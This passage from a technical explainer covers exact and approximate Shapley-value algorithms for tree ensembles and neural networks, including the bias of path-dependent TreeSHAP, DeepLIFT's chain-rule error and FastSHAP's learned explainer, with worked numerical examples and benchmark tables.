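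Nadel and Wettenstein's own algorithm, Woodelf, works with patterns of satisfied splits instead of pairing each explicand with every background row. At a given leaf, an input's effect depends only on which splits on the path it satisfies, so there are at most 2ᴴ patterns. Woodelf counts the background rows with each pattern, computes the average credit for each possible explicand pattern, and then looks up the explicand's actual pattern. Its running time depends on M + K instead of M × K. An earlier algorithm, PLTreeShap, achieved this in a different way.

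The table gives running times for 100 trees of depth 6 on two large datasets. The fraud dataset has about 472,000 explicands and 118,000 background rows, and the network-intrusion dataset has about 3.0 million explicands and 4.9 million background rows.

| Algorithm | Fraud data | Network-intrusion data |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP package, CPU | 10 days (estimate) | 8 years (estimate) |
| GPUTreeSHAP, GPU | 14 hours (estimate) | 3 months (estimate) |
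| PLTreeShap, CPU | 245 seconds | 44 minutes |
| Woodelf, CPU | 12 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Woodelf, GPU | 10 seconds | 16 seconds |

Few users need three million explanations, but at these speeds an analyst with a tree model can often use every available row as background. Doing so removes the error from choosing a subset of rows, which can be larger than the error from sampling coalitions.

Woodelf scales poorly with tree depth. Each split on a path allows three useful combinations, since the explicand, the background row or both may satisfy it. A path of depth H therefore has up to 3ᴴ pairs of patterns, which is 729 at depth 6 but about 14 million at depth 15. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces the 3ᴴ factor to 2ᴴ but adds a factor of H. It avoids a separate computation for the case where both inputs satisfy a split, because a leaf's credit in that case is the sum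 of its credits in the other two.

At depth 12, this cut the time on the fraud data from 58 minutes to under two. On a machine with 50 GB of memory, the original Woodelf failed beyond depth 15, while the new version handled depth 21. The difference matters in practice because an earlier study of 38 datasets found that the best maximum depth for XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, was around 13. For very deep trees or small datasets, Woodelf's preprocessing alone can still take longer than the older algorithms' full computation.

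### Trees without a background set

Many users run TreeSHAP without background rows. The software then uses path-dependent removal: when a split uses an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the fraction of training rows that took it. This defines a different game with its own bias, but algorithms can also compute its Shapley values exactly.

For one leaf, let rⱼ be the fraction for feature j, multiplied over all its splits on the path. Let sⱼ be 1 if the explicand satisfies all those splits and 0 if it doesn't. The leaf's coalition value is λ multiplied by sⱼ for each present feature on the path and rⱼ for each absent one. In the lender's tree, suppose that half the training rows had high debts and 40% of those also had high incomes. For the leaf with high debts and high income, λ = 0.3 and the explicand satisfies both splits, so the coalition values are:

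| Coalition | Leaf's contribution |
|---|---|
| ∅ | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06 |
| {debts} | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| {income} | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| {debts, income} | 0.3 |

The original TreeSHAP groups coalitions by size instead of listing them. For example, in the product (0.5 + y)(0.4 + y) = 0.2 + 0.9y + y², the coefficient of yᵏ multiplied by λ is the total value of all coalitions with k of the path's features present. TreeSHAP updates totals like these as it moves down the tree, which takes O(MTLH²) time. GPUTreeSHAP runs the same computation in parallel by splitting the trees into separate paths and packing paths of different lengths together to keep the processor busy.

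Linear TreeSHAP, which Peng Yu and colleagues introduced in 2022, reduces the time to O(MTLH). It stores each polynomial as its values at a set of points, so it can add up the polynomials of all the leaves below a split and apply the Shapley weights once. The algorithm is exact in theory, but its results can be badly wrong on a computer because converting those values back into coefficients involves inverting a Vandermonde matrix, whose entries are powers of the points. For deep trees this matrix is nearly singular, so inverting it greatly magnifies rounding errors. Li, Yu and Low (2026) found in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that Linear TreeSHAP's numerical error could be up to 10¹⁵ times that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap.

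### Replacing the sum with an integral

TreeGrad-Shap avoids the polynomial's coefficients by using Owen's integral, the formula behind multilinear sampling, which averages feature i's expected marginal contribution over inclusion probabilities q from 0 to 1. For a black-box model, that expectation has to come from sampled coalitions. For a leaf, it has a simple formula, because the expected value of a product of independent factors is the product of their expected values:

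$$\phi_i=\lambda\,(s_i-r_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}\bigl[(1-q)\,r_j+q\,s_j\bigr]\,dq$$

The product covers the other features on the path. For debts in the example, this gives 0.3 × 0.5 × ∫(0.4 + 0.6q) dq = 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. The table of coalition values gives the same answer, since debts contributes 0.06 when added first and 0.15 when added second, which average to 0.105.

The formula also covers a single background row, for which every rⱼ is 0 or 1. For a feature that must be present, the integral becomes

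$$\int_0^1 q^{\,p-1}(1-q)^n\,dq=\frac{(p-1)!\,n!}{(p+n)!}$$

which is the credit from Interventional TreeSHAP.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature computes such integrals by evaluating the function at a few chosen points and taking a weighted sum. With g points, it is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2g − 1. If a path tests u different features, the function inside the integral has degree at most u − 1, so ⌈u/2⌉ points are enough. In the example, u is 2, and the single point q = 1/2 gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, the exact value.

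TreeGrad-Shap uses as many quadrature points as exactness requires. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) does the same calculation with 8 points for every tree. This is exact for paths with up to 16 different features. For paths with more features it is an approximation, but the error of this kind of quadrature falls very quickly for smooth functions as points are added. XGBoost returns its results in single precision, which cannot reliably show differences much below one part in ten million, so quadrature errors below that level have no visible effect.

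Wettenstein and colleagues tested this on a model of clothing images whose trees reached depth 52, with up to 48 different features on a path. Exact values would require 24 points. They measured how closely the attributions added up to the correct total, and found acceptable accuracy with 6 points and no practical improvement beyond 8. They also found that the individual values differed from TreeGrad-Shap's by at most about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ across nine models, including this one.

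The original TreeSHAP became unstable on the same images beyond depth 32. It subtracts large coefficients from one another, which magnifies rounding errors, whereas the factors in the integral are all between 0 and 1. With 8 points, the approximate method was more accurate than the exact one.

The table compares the algorithms for path-dependent removal, with u as the largest number of different features on any path.

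| Algorithm | Time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, GPUTreeSHAP | O(MTLH²) | Slow on deep trees, where TreeSHAP can also be unstable |
| FastTreeSHAP v2, Woodelf | O(MTLH), plus preprocessing | Preprocessing grows exponentially with depth |
| Linear TreeSHAP | O(MTLH) | Severe rounding errors |
| TreeGrad-Shap | O(MTL⌈u/2⌉) | More points needed for longer paths |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | O(MTL) with 8 points | No guarantee of exactness when u exceeds 16 |

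On 12 XGBoost models, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU, with a median of 3.84. The smallest gain was on a house-price model with trees of depth 6, where both methods took about 3 milliseconds for 1,000 explicands. The largest gain was on the deep image model, where the time fell from 8.3 seconds to 0.8 seconds. On a GPU, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeSHAP, which cannot process trees deeper than 32.

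XGBoost adopted the method in version 3.3.0, and the release notes (June 2026) list speed and numerical stability as the benefits. The SHAP package calls XGBoost's own code for path-dependent values, so SHAP users get the faster algorithm by upgrading XGBoost. The change does not speed up the computation of marginal Shapley values, which still requires a background set and an algorithm such as Interventional TreeSHAP or Woodelf.

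### Other models with exact solutions

The integral works for any game in which each coalition value is a product of one factor per feature. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, apply it to these product games and to weighted sums of them. One example is the Cox model from survival analysis, which multiplies a patient's hazard (the rate at which an event such as death occurs) by a factor for each feature. If two features multiply the hazard by 2 and 3 relative to the baseline, it rises from 1 to 6. Their Shapley values are

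$$\phi_1=(2-1)\int_0^1(1+2q)\,dq=2,\qquad \phi_2=(3-1)\int_0^1(1+q)\,dq=3$$

which add up to the increase of 5.

The odds from a logistic regression are also a product of one factor per feature. LinearSHAP therefore gives exact Shapley values for the log-odds, and quadrature gives them for the odds, although computing them for the probability is intractable in general.

Kernel methods, such as support vector machines, predict with a weighted sum of similarities between the input and the training points. The common Gaussian kernel is a product of one similarity per feature, so each training point adds one product game. Computation time grows with the number of training points but not exponentially with the number of features.

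QuadraSHAP needs ⌈d/2⌉ quadrature points to compute exact Shapley values for a product game with d features, and it computes all d values in O(d²) time. It can also calculate in advance how many points will keep every feature's error below a chosen limit. This number is often much smaller than ⌈d/2⌉ when most factors are close to 1, because those factors barely change the product.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on a survival model with 396,065 features. The exact calculation took about five minutes of GPU time per explanation, and allowing an error of up to 10⁻⁶ reduced this to 0.36 seconds. The guarantee covers quadrature error but not rounding error. The algorithm adds the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying the factors directly, because the product of so many could become too large or too small for the computer to represent.

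*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) reports that exact methods also exist for Gaussian processes and some graph neural networks, and it introduces a method that uses the structure of a causal graph. In this version of the game, v(S) is the expected outcome after an intervention sets the features in S to the explicand's values. If every causal path from features 1, 2 and 4 to the outcome passes through feature 3, setting them makes no difference once feature 3 is set. The coalitions {3} and {1, 2, 3, 4} therefore have the same value, which the algorithm needs to compute only once. The number of values it must compute ranges from d to 2ᵈ depending on the graph, so exact computation can be fast for a sparse graph but infeasible for a dense one.

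## Why can path-dependent TreeSHAP be biased?

The fast tree algorithms for path-dependent removal sum over all 2ᵈ coalitions without sampling, so any substantial bias must come from the coalition values, v(S). Path-dependent TreeSHAP computes these values from how many training rows passed through each tree branch. These counts are generally not enough to determine either the marginal or the conditional expectation.

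### What the rule was meant to estimate

At a split on an absent feature, path-dependent TreeSHAP averages the two branches, weighting each by its share of the node's training rows. Lundberg, Erion and Lee proposed this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) as an estimate of the conditional expectation. They described a leaf's weight as the proportion of matching training rows that fall into it, where a matching row is one that agrees with the explicand on the present features. But the weight can differ from that proportion, as a small example shows.

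### Two trees for one function

Suppose a model has two features, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 only if both are 1. The explicand is (1, 1), and the data have these probabilities:

| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| x₁ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The average output is 0.4 and the prediction is 1, so the Shapley values must add up to 0.6. For two features, the formula is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

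and φ₂ is the same with the features swapped. Every removal rule considered here gives v(∅) = 0.4 and v({1, 2}) = 1, so only v({1}) and v({2}) can differ.

One tree for this model splits on x₁ first, returning 0 if x₁ = 0 and splitting on x₂ otherwise. Assume the training rows match the probabilities exactly. If only feature 1 is present, the rule follows x₁ = 1 to the second split, where 0.4/0.5 = 80% of the rows have x₂ = 1, so v({1}) = 0.8. If only feature 2 is present, the rule follows both branches at the root and weights each by 0.5. With x₂ = 1, the x₁ = 1 branch outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, so v({2}) = 0.5.

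An equivalent tree splits on x₂ first. If only feature 1 is present, the rule gives the x₂ = 1 branch a weight of 0.6, so v({1}) = 0.6. If only feature 2 is present, the rule follows the x₂ = 1 branch to the split on x₁. In that branch, 0.4/0.6 = 67% of the rows have x₁ = 1, so v({2}) = 0.67.

The marginal rule fills in the absent feature without conditioning on the present one, so v({1}) = P(x₂ = 1) = 0.6 and v({2}) = P(x₁ = 1) = 0.5. The conditional rule gives v({1}) = P(x₂ = 1 | x₁ = 1) = 0.8 and v({2}) = P(x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 1) = 0.67.

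| Removal rule | v({1}) | v({2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on x₁ first | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on x₂ first | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Marginal | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The two trees return the same output for every input, but path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks feature 1 first for one tree and feature 2 first for the other. The marginal and conditional values depend only on the function and the data, and both rank feature 1 first. All four pairs of values add up to 0.6, so the SHAP package's additivity check, which compares this sum with the model's output, cannot detect the problem.

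In each tree, one coalition value is conditional and the other is marginal. The counts at a node cover only the rows that passed the splits above it, so they reflect the values of the features tested there but not the value of a present feature that the tree tests further down. When x₁ is at the root and only feature 2 is present, the rule should give more weight to x₁ = 1, because x₂ = 1 makes x₁ = 1 more likely. Instead, the rule uses the 50% share among all rows.

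Van den Broeck and colleagues describe this error as a failure to normalize by the probability of the condition. In the first tree, 40% of all rows reach the leaf with output 1, and 60% have x₂ = 1, so the conditional expectation is 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls the error the "path dependency problem" and attributes it to an implicit assumption that the splitting features are independent of the others.

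No formula that uses only the same counts could remove this bias. The first tree records that 50% of the rows have x₁ = 0, but not how many of those rows have x₂ = 1. Any number of them could, from none to all, without changing the counts. Depending on that number, the marginal Shapley values would range from (0.25, 0.35) to (0.50, 0.10), but path-dependent TreeSHAP would always return (0.45, 0.15).

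### Why more training data does not help

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that path-dependent values generally approach neither the marginal nor the conditional values as the training set grows. More rows make the recorded shares more accurate, but the rule still combines them incorrectly. Extending every split of a single tree across the whole input space divides that space into a grid of cells. The tree's marginal values are weighted sums of the cells' probabilities, but a leaf can cover several cells, and the tree records only their combined count.

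Of the two equivalent trees in the example above, a training algorithm would probably choose the one that splits on x₁ first, because that split leaves a weighted Gini impurity (a measure of how mixed the outputs are within each branch) of 0.16, compared with 0.27 for x₂. Filom and colleagues therefore constructed two equivalent regression trees whose first splits are almost equally good by the usual criteria. The order of the two features still differs between these trees for at least 27% of the data. A small change in the training sample could switch the algorithm from one tree to the other, and so change the explanation without changing any prediction.

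This could matter in lending, where the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. Two applicants with the same data and the same predicted risk could receive different reasons.

### How large is the bias in practice?

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) measured path-dependent TreeSHAP's error against conditional Shapley values in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*. They generated 10,000 rows with five Gaussian features, a correlation of 0.7 and a linear response, and trained a random forest on them. Because they knew the distribution of the features, they could compute the conditional values by simulation.

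For each of 1,000 new predictions, each feature's error was divided by the size of its true Shapley value, and the five results were added up. TreeSHAP's total averaged 3.31, or about 66% per feature. This measure can exaggerate the problem, because a small error counts heavily when the true value is close to zero. The rankings were less affected, with TreeSHAP scoring 86% on identifying the features with the highest and lowest Shapley values.

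Their own method, the Leaf estimator, had a total relative error of 0.90 and scored 94% on the ranking test. For each leaf, it finds the rows that meet the leaf's conditions on the present features and computes the share of those rows that reach the leaf. It then rescales the shares to sum to 1. In the tree that splits on x₁ first, with only feature 2 present, the shares are 2/3 for the leaf with output 1 and 1/2 for the x₁ = 0 leaf. Rescaling gives v({2}) = 0.57, which is closer to the correct 0.67 than TreeSHAP's 0.5 but still biased.

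The Leaf estimator needs a dataset and takes longer to run. On census data with 12 features, it took 64 seconds to compute 1,000 explanations, while TreeSHAP took 3.3 seconds. When Amoukou and colleagues varied the correlation between features from 0 to 0.99, TreeSHAP did well with independent features but became less accurate than the Leaf estimator as the correlation grew.

In *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, Bénard (2025) asked which target path-dependent TreeSHAP comes closest to. The Hoeffding decomposition splits a function into main effects, which depend on one feature each, and interactions, which must each be uncorrelated with the main effects of their features. TreeHFD estimates this decomposition for a tree ensemble.

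The test used six Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.5 and a response that included a sine wave and two pairwise products. Bénard trained an XGBoost model on 5,000 rows, used TreeSHAP to break its output into main effects and interactions, and compared these with three theoretical decompositions. The table shows the sum of the mean squared errors for the six main effects and the two interactions in the true function.

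| Method | Target | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | Hoeffding decomposition | 1.2 |
| TreeSHAP | Marginal decomposition | 2.7 |
| TreeSHAP | Conditional decomposition | 4.4 |
| TreeHFD | Hoeffding decomposition | 0.15 |

TreeSHAP was closest to the Hoeffding decomposition, although its error was about eight times TreeHFD's on the same kind of model. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 rows reduced TreeHFD's error from 0.55 to 0.14, but TreeSHAP's stayed between 1.20 and 1.27. These are errors in the separate terms, and some may cancel when the terms are combined into one Shapley value per feature.

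On California house prices, TreeHFD's main effect for longitude had a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, but the peak was barely visible in TreeSHAP's. TreeSHAP assigned much of the location effect to the interaction between longitude and latitude, which accounted for 16% of the model's output variance, compared with 4% in TreeHFD. Bénard also found that TreeSHAP's main effects varied more between neighbouring inputs on all nine real datasets tested. This comparison was with TreeHFD, so it does not show that marginal Shapley values would be smoother.

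### When the rule is harmless

If the features are independent, the values of features higher up a path do not affect the shares at the splits below. The path-dependent, marginal and conditional rules then agree, apart from sampling error. If x₁ and x₂ were independent in the example, with the same overall probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, all four rows of the table would give (0.40, 0.30).

For path-dependent TreeSHAP to match the marginal values, only the features within each tree need to be independent of one another, because features that a tree doesn't use don't affect its marginal game. A tree that splits on a single feature therefore gives exact marginal values for the training data, even if that feature is strongly correlated with others. Deeper trees usually combine more features, so they create more opportunities for bias.

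The biases of different trees can also partly cancel. Averaging the two trees in the example would give (0.36, 0.24), halfway between the marginal and conditional values. But a trained ensemble may not contain such a balanced mixture, and strongly predictive features often appear near the root of many trees.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP is a poor substitute for conditional Shapley values when the aim is to find features that act through other features, because, like the marginal rule, it assigns a value of zero to any feature that no tree splits on.

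### The case for using it

According to Wettenstein and colleagues, path-dependent SHAP is the most widely used variant for tree ensembles because it is efficient, even though it can give different explanations for equivalent trees. It needs no background set, so a user can explain a model without access to the training data. Its counts also come from all the training rows, which avoids the random error of a small background sample.

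These advantages matter most when the data are unavailable or speed is essential. If a user has the data, newer algorithms such as Woodelf make it practical to compute marginal values with a large background set, so speed is a weaker reason to choose the path-dependent method.

For CatBoost models, users can get marginal Shapley values without a background set. CatBoost, a library for boosted trees, builds symmetric trees, which use the same feature and threshold for every split at a given level. The leaves therefore form a complete grid, and their counts contain the probabilities that the marginal rule needs. Path-dependent TreeSHAP does not combine these counts correctly and can still be biased. An algorithm by Filom and colleagues uses the same counts to compute marginal Shapley values based on the whole training set. It calculates the values for every leaf in advance and looks them up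 for each explicand.

### What the libraries return by default

Users of the SHAP package can get path-dependent values without choosing them. The `feature_perturbation` setting selects the removal rule, and its default, `"auto"`, uses the path-dependent rule unless the user supplies background data. With background data, it uses the marginal rule, which the package calls "interventional".

| Call | Removal rule |
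|---|---|
| `shap.TreeExplainer(model)` | Path-dependent |
| `shap.TreeExplainer(model, data=background)` | Marginal |
| XGBoost: `predict(..., pred_contribs=True)` | Path-dependent |
| LightGBM: `predict(..., pred_contrib=True)` | Path-dependent |

The documentation for XGBoost's *Prediction* functions describes the result as "exact TreeSHAP feature attributions". These attributions are exact for the path-dependent game, not for marginal or conditional Shapley values. *Census income classification with LightGBM* notes that `TreeExplainer` calls the implementation built into LightGBM, another library for boosted trees, and the tutorial's example passes only the model to it.

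The `"auto"` setting was introduced in SHAP version 0.47, released in March 2025 (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026). The earlier default was `"interventional"`, so anyone comparing results across versions should set the rule explicitly. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows for the marginal rule. Explaining a classifier's probability instead of its raw output also requires background data, because the package currently supports this only with the marginal rule.

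## What accuracy is lost in the fast methods for neural networks?

Exact tree algorithms rely on a tree's prediction being a sum over leaves. A deep neural network has no comparable decomposition, because each layer applies nonlinear functions to combinations of the previous layer's outputs. Sampling works for any network, but each coalition value requires at least one run of the model, which may be very large. Faster methods pass credit backwards through the layers, restrict the network's architecture, or train a second network to predict the attributions, but nearly all of them are biased.

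### Passing credit back through the layers

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT to fix a weakness of gradients. If a unit has saturated, small changes to its input no longer affect its output. Its gradient is then zero, and it gets no credit even if it produced the prediction. DeepLIFT instead uses the whole change between a baseline and the explicand:

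1. Run the network on both inputs and record how much each unit's value changes.
2. Give each connection in a linear layer a multiplier equal to its weight.
3. Give each nonlinear unit a multiplier equal to the change in its output divided by the change in its input. This is the Rescale rule.
4. Work backwards from the output, multiplying along each path and adding up the paths, to get one multiplier per feature.
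5. Multiply each feature's multiplier by the feature's own change from the baseline.

The calculation takes about as long as one backward pass through the network, and the attributions always add up to the difference between the two outputs. Step 4 imitates the chain rule of calculus, but *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) points out that Shapley values do not obey a chain rule in general.

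A network with a single ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, is enough to show the problem. Take f = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the explicand (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The coalition values are v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 2, v({2}) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 1, so the exact Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-2)=-0.5$$

Under the Rescale rule, the ReLU's multiplier is 1 because its input and output both rise from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore treats the network as x₁ − x₂ and returns (2, −1). This doesn't account for the fact that adding feature 2 first has no effect, because the ReLU's output is already zero.

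Sarpong and Commey state that DeepSHAP, which extends the Rescale rule, is exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline. But the example is such a network, and both attributions are wrong by 0.5. The statement holds if each ReLU is either on for every coalition or off for every coalition, because the network is then linear over all the inputs used to compute the Shapley values.

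Both (2, −1) and (1.5, −0.5) add up to the correct total of 1. DeepLIFT guarantees the correct total at every unit by construction, so, as with permutation sampling, a correct total is not evidence that the individual values are accurate.

The Rescale rule can also give different answers for equivalent networks, much as path-dependent TreeSHAP does for equivalent trees. These two networks have the same output for every input:

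$$\max\bigl(0,\ \max(0,x_1)-1-\max(0,x_2)\bigr),\qquad \max\bigl(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1)-\max(0,x_2)\bigr)$$

For the explicand (3, 1) and a baseline of zeros, Rescale gives (1.5, −0.5) for the network on the left and (2, −1) for the one on the right. The exact values are (1.5, −0.5) for both.

### Separating positive and negative changes

Shrikumar and colleagues also proposed a more accurate rule, RevealCancel. It splits the change in a unit's input into positive and negative parts and computes exact Shapley values for each. In the first example, the parts are +2 from feature 1 and −1 from feature 2. The positive part raises the output by 2 when added first and by 1 when added second, for an average of 1.5. The negative part gets −0.5. These are also the features' exact Shapley values, because each part comes from a single feature.

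The choice between DeepLIFT's Rescale and RevealCancel rules can change which features appear to matter. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two inputs as x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). At (2, 1), Rescale gives attributions of (0, 1), so feature 1 appears irrelevant. RevealCancel gives (0.5, 0.5), which are the exact Shapley values.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that when several features have effects of the same sign, RevealCancel divides their joint credit as Rescale would. For max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (2, 1), with a baseline of zeros, both changes are positive, so RevealCancel splits the output of 1 in proportion to them and returns (0.67, 0.33). The exact Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), because neither feature alone makes the output positive.

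*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) compared the Rescale and RevealCancel rules with exact Shapley values on 100 explicands for a single ReLU with four inputs. A modified RevealCancel rule was much closer to the exact values than Rescale and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel. This test on one unit does not measure the error that builds up across many layers.

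Users sometimes prefer a less accurate rule. On simulated DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noisy results by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer. Rescale gives no credit to inputs that don't activate a unit, which helps if such inputs are mostly noise.

### DeepSHAP and its background rows

DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT once for each background row and averages the results. The original 2017 version used the average input as its only baseline, which is wrong for nonlinear models. In 2019, Chen and colleagues switched to averaging the results over background rows, which matches the definition of marginal Shapley values. DeepSHAP is still not exact, because DeepLIFT's values for each row are approximate.

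Suppose the background for max(0, x₁ − x₂) consists of (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the explicand is still (2, 1). For the row (1, 0), the ReLU's input is never negative, so Rescale gives the exact values, (1, −1). Averaged over both rows, DeepSHAP's values are (1.5, −1), while the exact marginal values are (1.25, −0.75). Including the second row reduces the error in each value from 0.5 to 0.25. Adding more rows of both kinds in the same proportions would leave it at 0.25.

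A varied background does correct a different problem, which is that a pixel equal to its value in a single baseline cannot get any credit. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explained an image classifier with an all-black baseline and found that dark pixels got little credit even where they looked important. Using 1,000 random training images as baselines gave dark regions more credit.

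A user might accept DeepSHAP's bias because, as the same paper shows, the method can pass attributions through a chain of different models, using TreeSHAP for a tree ensemble and DeepLIFT for a neural network. A bank whose loan model uses another company's credit score could explain a decision in terms of the original features without either institution sharing its model. Sampling estimators would need access to the whole chain.

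### Propagating averages instead of single inputs

DASP (Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation) keeps more of the Shapley formula. For each coalition size, it estimates a feature's average marginal contribution to a random coalition of that size, then averages over the sizes. It describes the inputs these coalitions produce by a mean and a variance, and passes both through the network layer by layer instead of sampling coalitions.

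One source of bias is the assumption that each unit's input follows a normal distribution. If a ReLU's input is +1 for half the coalitions and −1 for the other half, its average output is 0.5. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives about 0.40.

DASP also treats the inputs to each layer as independent, although units in a hidden layer depend on the same input features. For example, if two units always have identical outputs and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the difference is always zero. DASP would still assign that difference a positive variance, so it would estimate a positive average output for a ReLU applied to it instead of zero.

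In tests on three datasets and architectures, Ancona and colleagues found that DASP approximated Shapley values significantly better than existing attribution methods for neural networks. In a 2022 review, Chen and colleagues also rank DeepLIFT as more biased than DASP. These comparisons rank the methods, but a user cannot predict from them how large DASP's error will be on a new network.

DASP's advantage is less useful because it needs up to d² runs of the network for d features, or 10,000 for a hundred features, and each run must compute variances as well as means. Permutation sampling could evaluate about a hundred orderings with the same number of ordinary runs, and further sampling would reduce its remaining error. The published version of DASP also covers only linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, so it does not apply directly to the attention layers in transformers.

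### Building a network that is easy to explain

*Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) avoids the problem by changing the model. It introduces ShapNets, which are built from small modules with two to four inputs each. A module with four inputs has only 16 coalitions, so it can compute its baseline Shapley values exactly while making a prediction.

A shallow ShapNet sums the outputs of one layer of modules, so its attributions are exact by additivity. However, it cannot represent an interaction among more features than one module takes as input, and according to the 2022 review, its predictions are less accurate than those of other deep models. If each module has two inputs, the model has no interactions above order 2, and paired KernelSHAP can also explain it exactly, from only 2d coalition values. The architecture therefore saves less computation than a comparison with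 all 2ᵈ coalitions suggests.

A deep ShapNet feeds each layer's attributions into the next layer. This permits larger interactions but brings back the chain-rule error. Suppose one module receives x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1, and computes their product. With a baseline of zeros, it gives each feature 0.5. The next layer multiplies feature 1's share by x₃ = 1 and passes feature 2's share on unchanged. As a function of the inputs, the network is

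$$f=\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3+\tfrac12x_1x_2$$

The deep ShapNet's attributions are (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), while the exact Shapley values are about (0.42, 0.42, 0.17). Features 1 and 2 play identical roles in f, so their attributions should be equal, but the deep ShapNet gives feature 2 twice as much as feature 1. Wang and colleagues prove that the attributions always add up to the correct total, which is 1 here, and that a feature equal to its baseline gets zero, but neither property prevents this error.

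The 2022 review ranks both ShapNets and DASP as less biased than DeepLIFT. ShapNets cannot explain an already trained network. They are useful mainly when a developer wants attributions to influence training, for example by penalizing a model that spreads credit over many features.

### Learning to predict the attributions

A learned explainer is a second network that takes an explicand and returns all d attributions in one pass. An obvious way to train it would be to compute accurate Shapley values for thousands of explicands, which is the expense it is supposed to avoid. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained it on individual coalition values instead, using the least-squares fit behind KernelSHAP. Their objective is

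$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where vₓ is the game for explicand x, φᵢ(x; θ) is the explainer's output, and KernelSHAP's probabilities determine how often each coalition S appears. Each training step draws some explicands and coalitions, computes the coalition values, and adjusts the explainer to reduce the squared error. To give the attributions the right total, FastSHAP can divide any gap equally among the features.

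For any one explicand, the Shapley values minimize this error among attributions with the correct total. An explainer that reached the global minimum would therefore return exact values for essentially all inputs from the training distribution. A real explainer is less accurate because its capacity, data and training time are limited, and two training runs can produce different explainers. The theorem also does not cover inputs unlike the training data, and users often most want to explain unusual cases.

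FastSHAP works with any removal rule. By default, it computes coalition values with a masked surrogate and so inherits the surrogate's bias.

Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP with converged KernelSHAP runs on news data (60 features), census data (12) and bankruptcy data (96). The table shows how many model evaluations per explanation the sampling methods needed to match FastSHAP's accuracy.

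| Estimator | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP, paired sampling | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling, paired orderings | 200–500 |

FastSHAP was thus about as accurate as a short run of a good sampling estimator. A user who needs a smaller error can extend the sampling run, but running FastSHAP again returns the same values. On the census data, evaluating all 4,096 coalitions would give exact Shapley values for the game. The converged runs used the same coalition values as FastSHAP, so the comparison doesn't measure any error in the surrogate.

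On a fourth dataset, with 17 features, the sampling methods needed between 200 and nearly 1,000 evaluations to match FastSHAP. FastSHAP had this advantage under all three removal rules used to compute coalition values (the surrogate, the marginal rule and a fixed baseline).

Jethani and colleagues divided each image into 196 regions, too many for them to compute accurate Shapley values, so they measured how a classifier's accuracy changed as they removed or revealed the regions ranked highest. When they removed regions from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, average accuracy was 0.42 with FastSHAP's ranking, 0.54 with KernelSHAP's (run with the masked surrogate) and 0.65 with DeepSHAP's, where lower is better. When they revealed regions, where higher is better, average accuracy was 0.86 with KernelSHAP, 0.79 with DeepSHAP and 0.78 with FastSHAP. These tests assess rankings, so they cannot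 show which method's values were closest to the Shapley values.

### Training on noisy estimates

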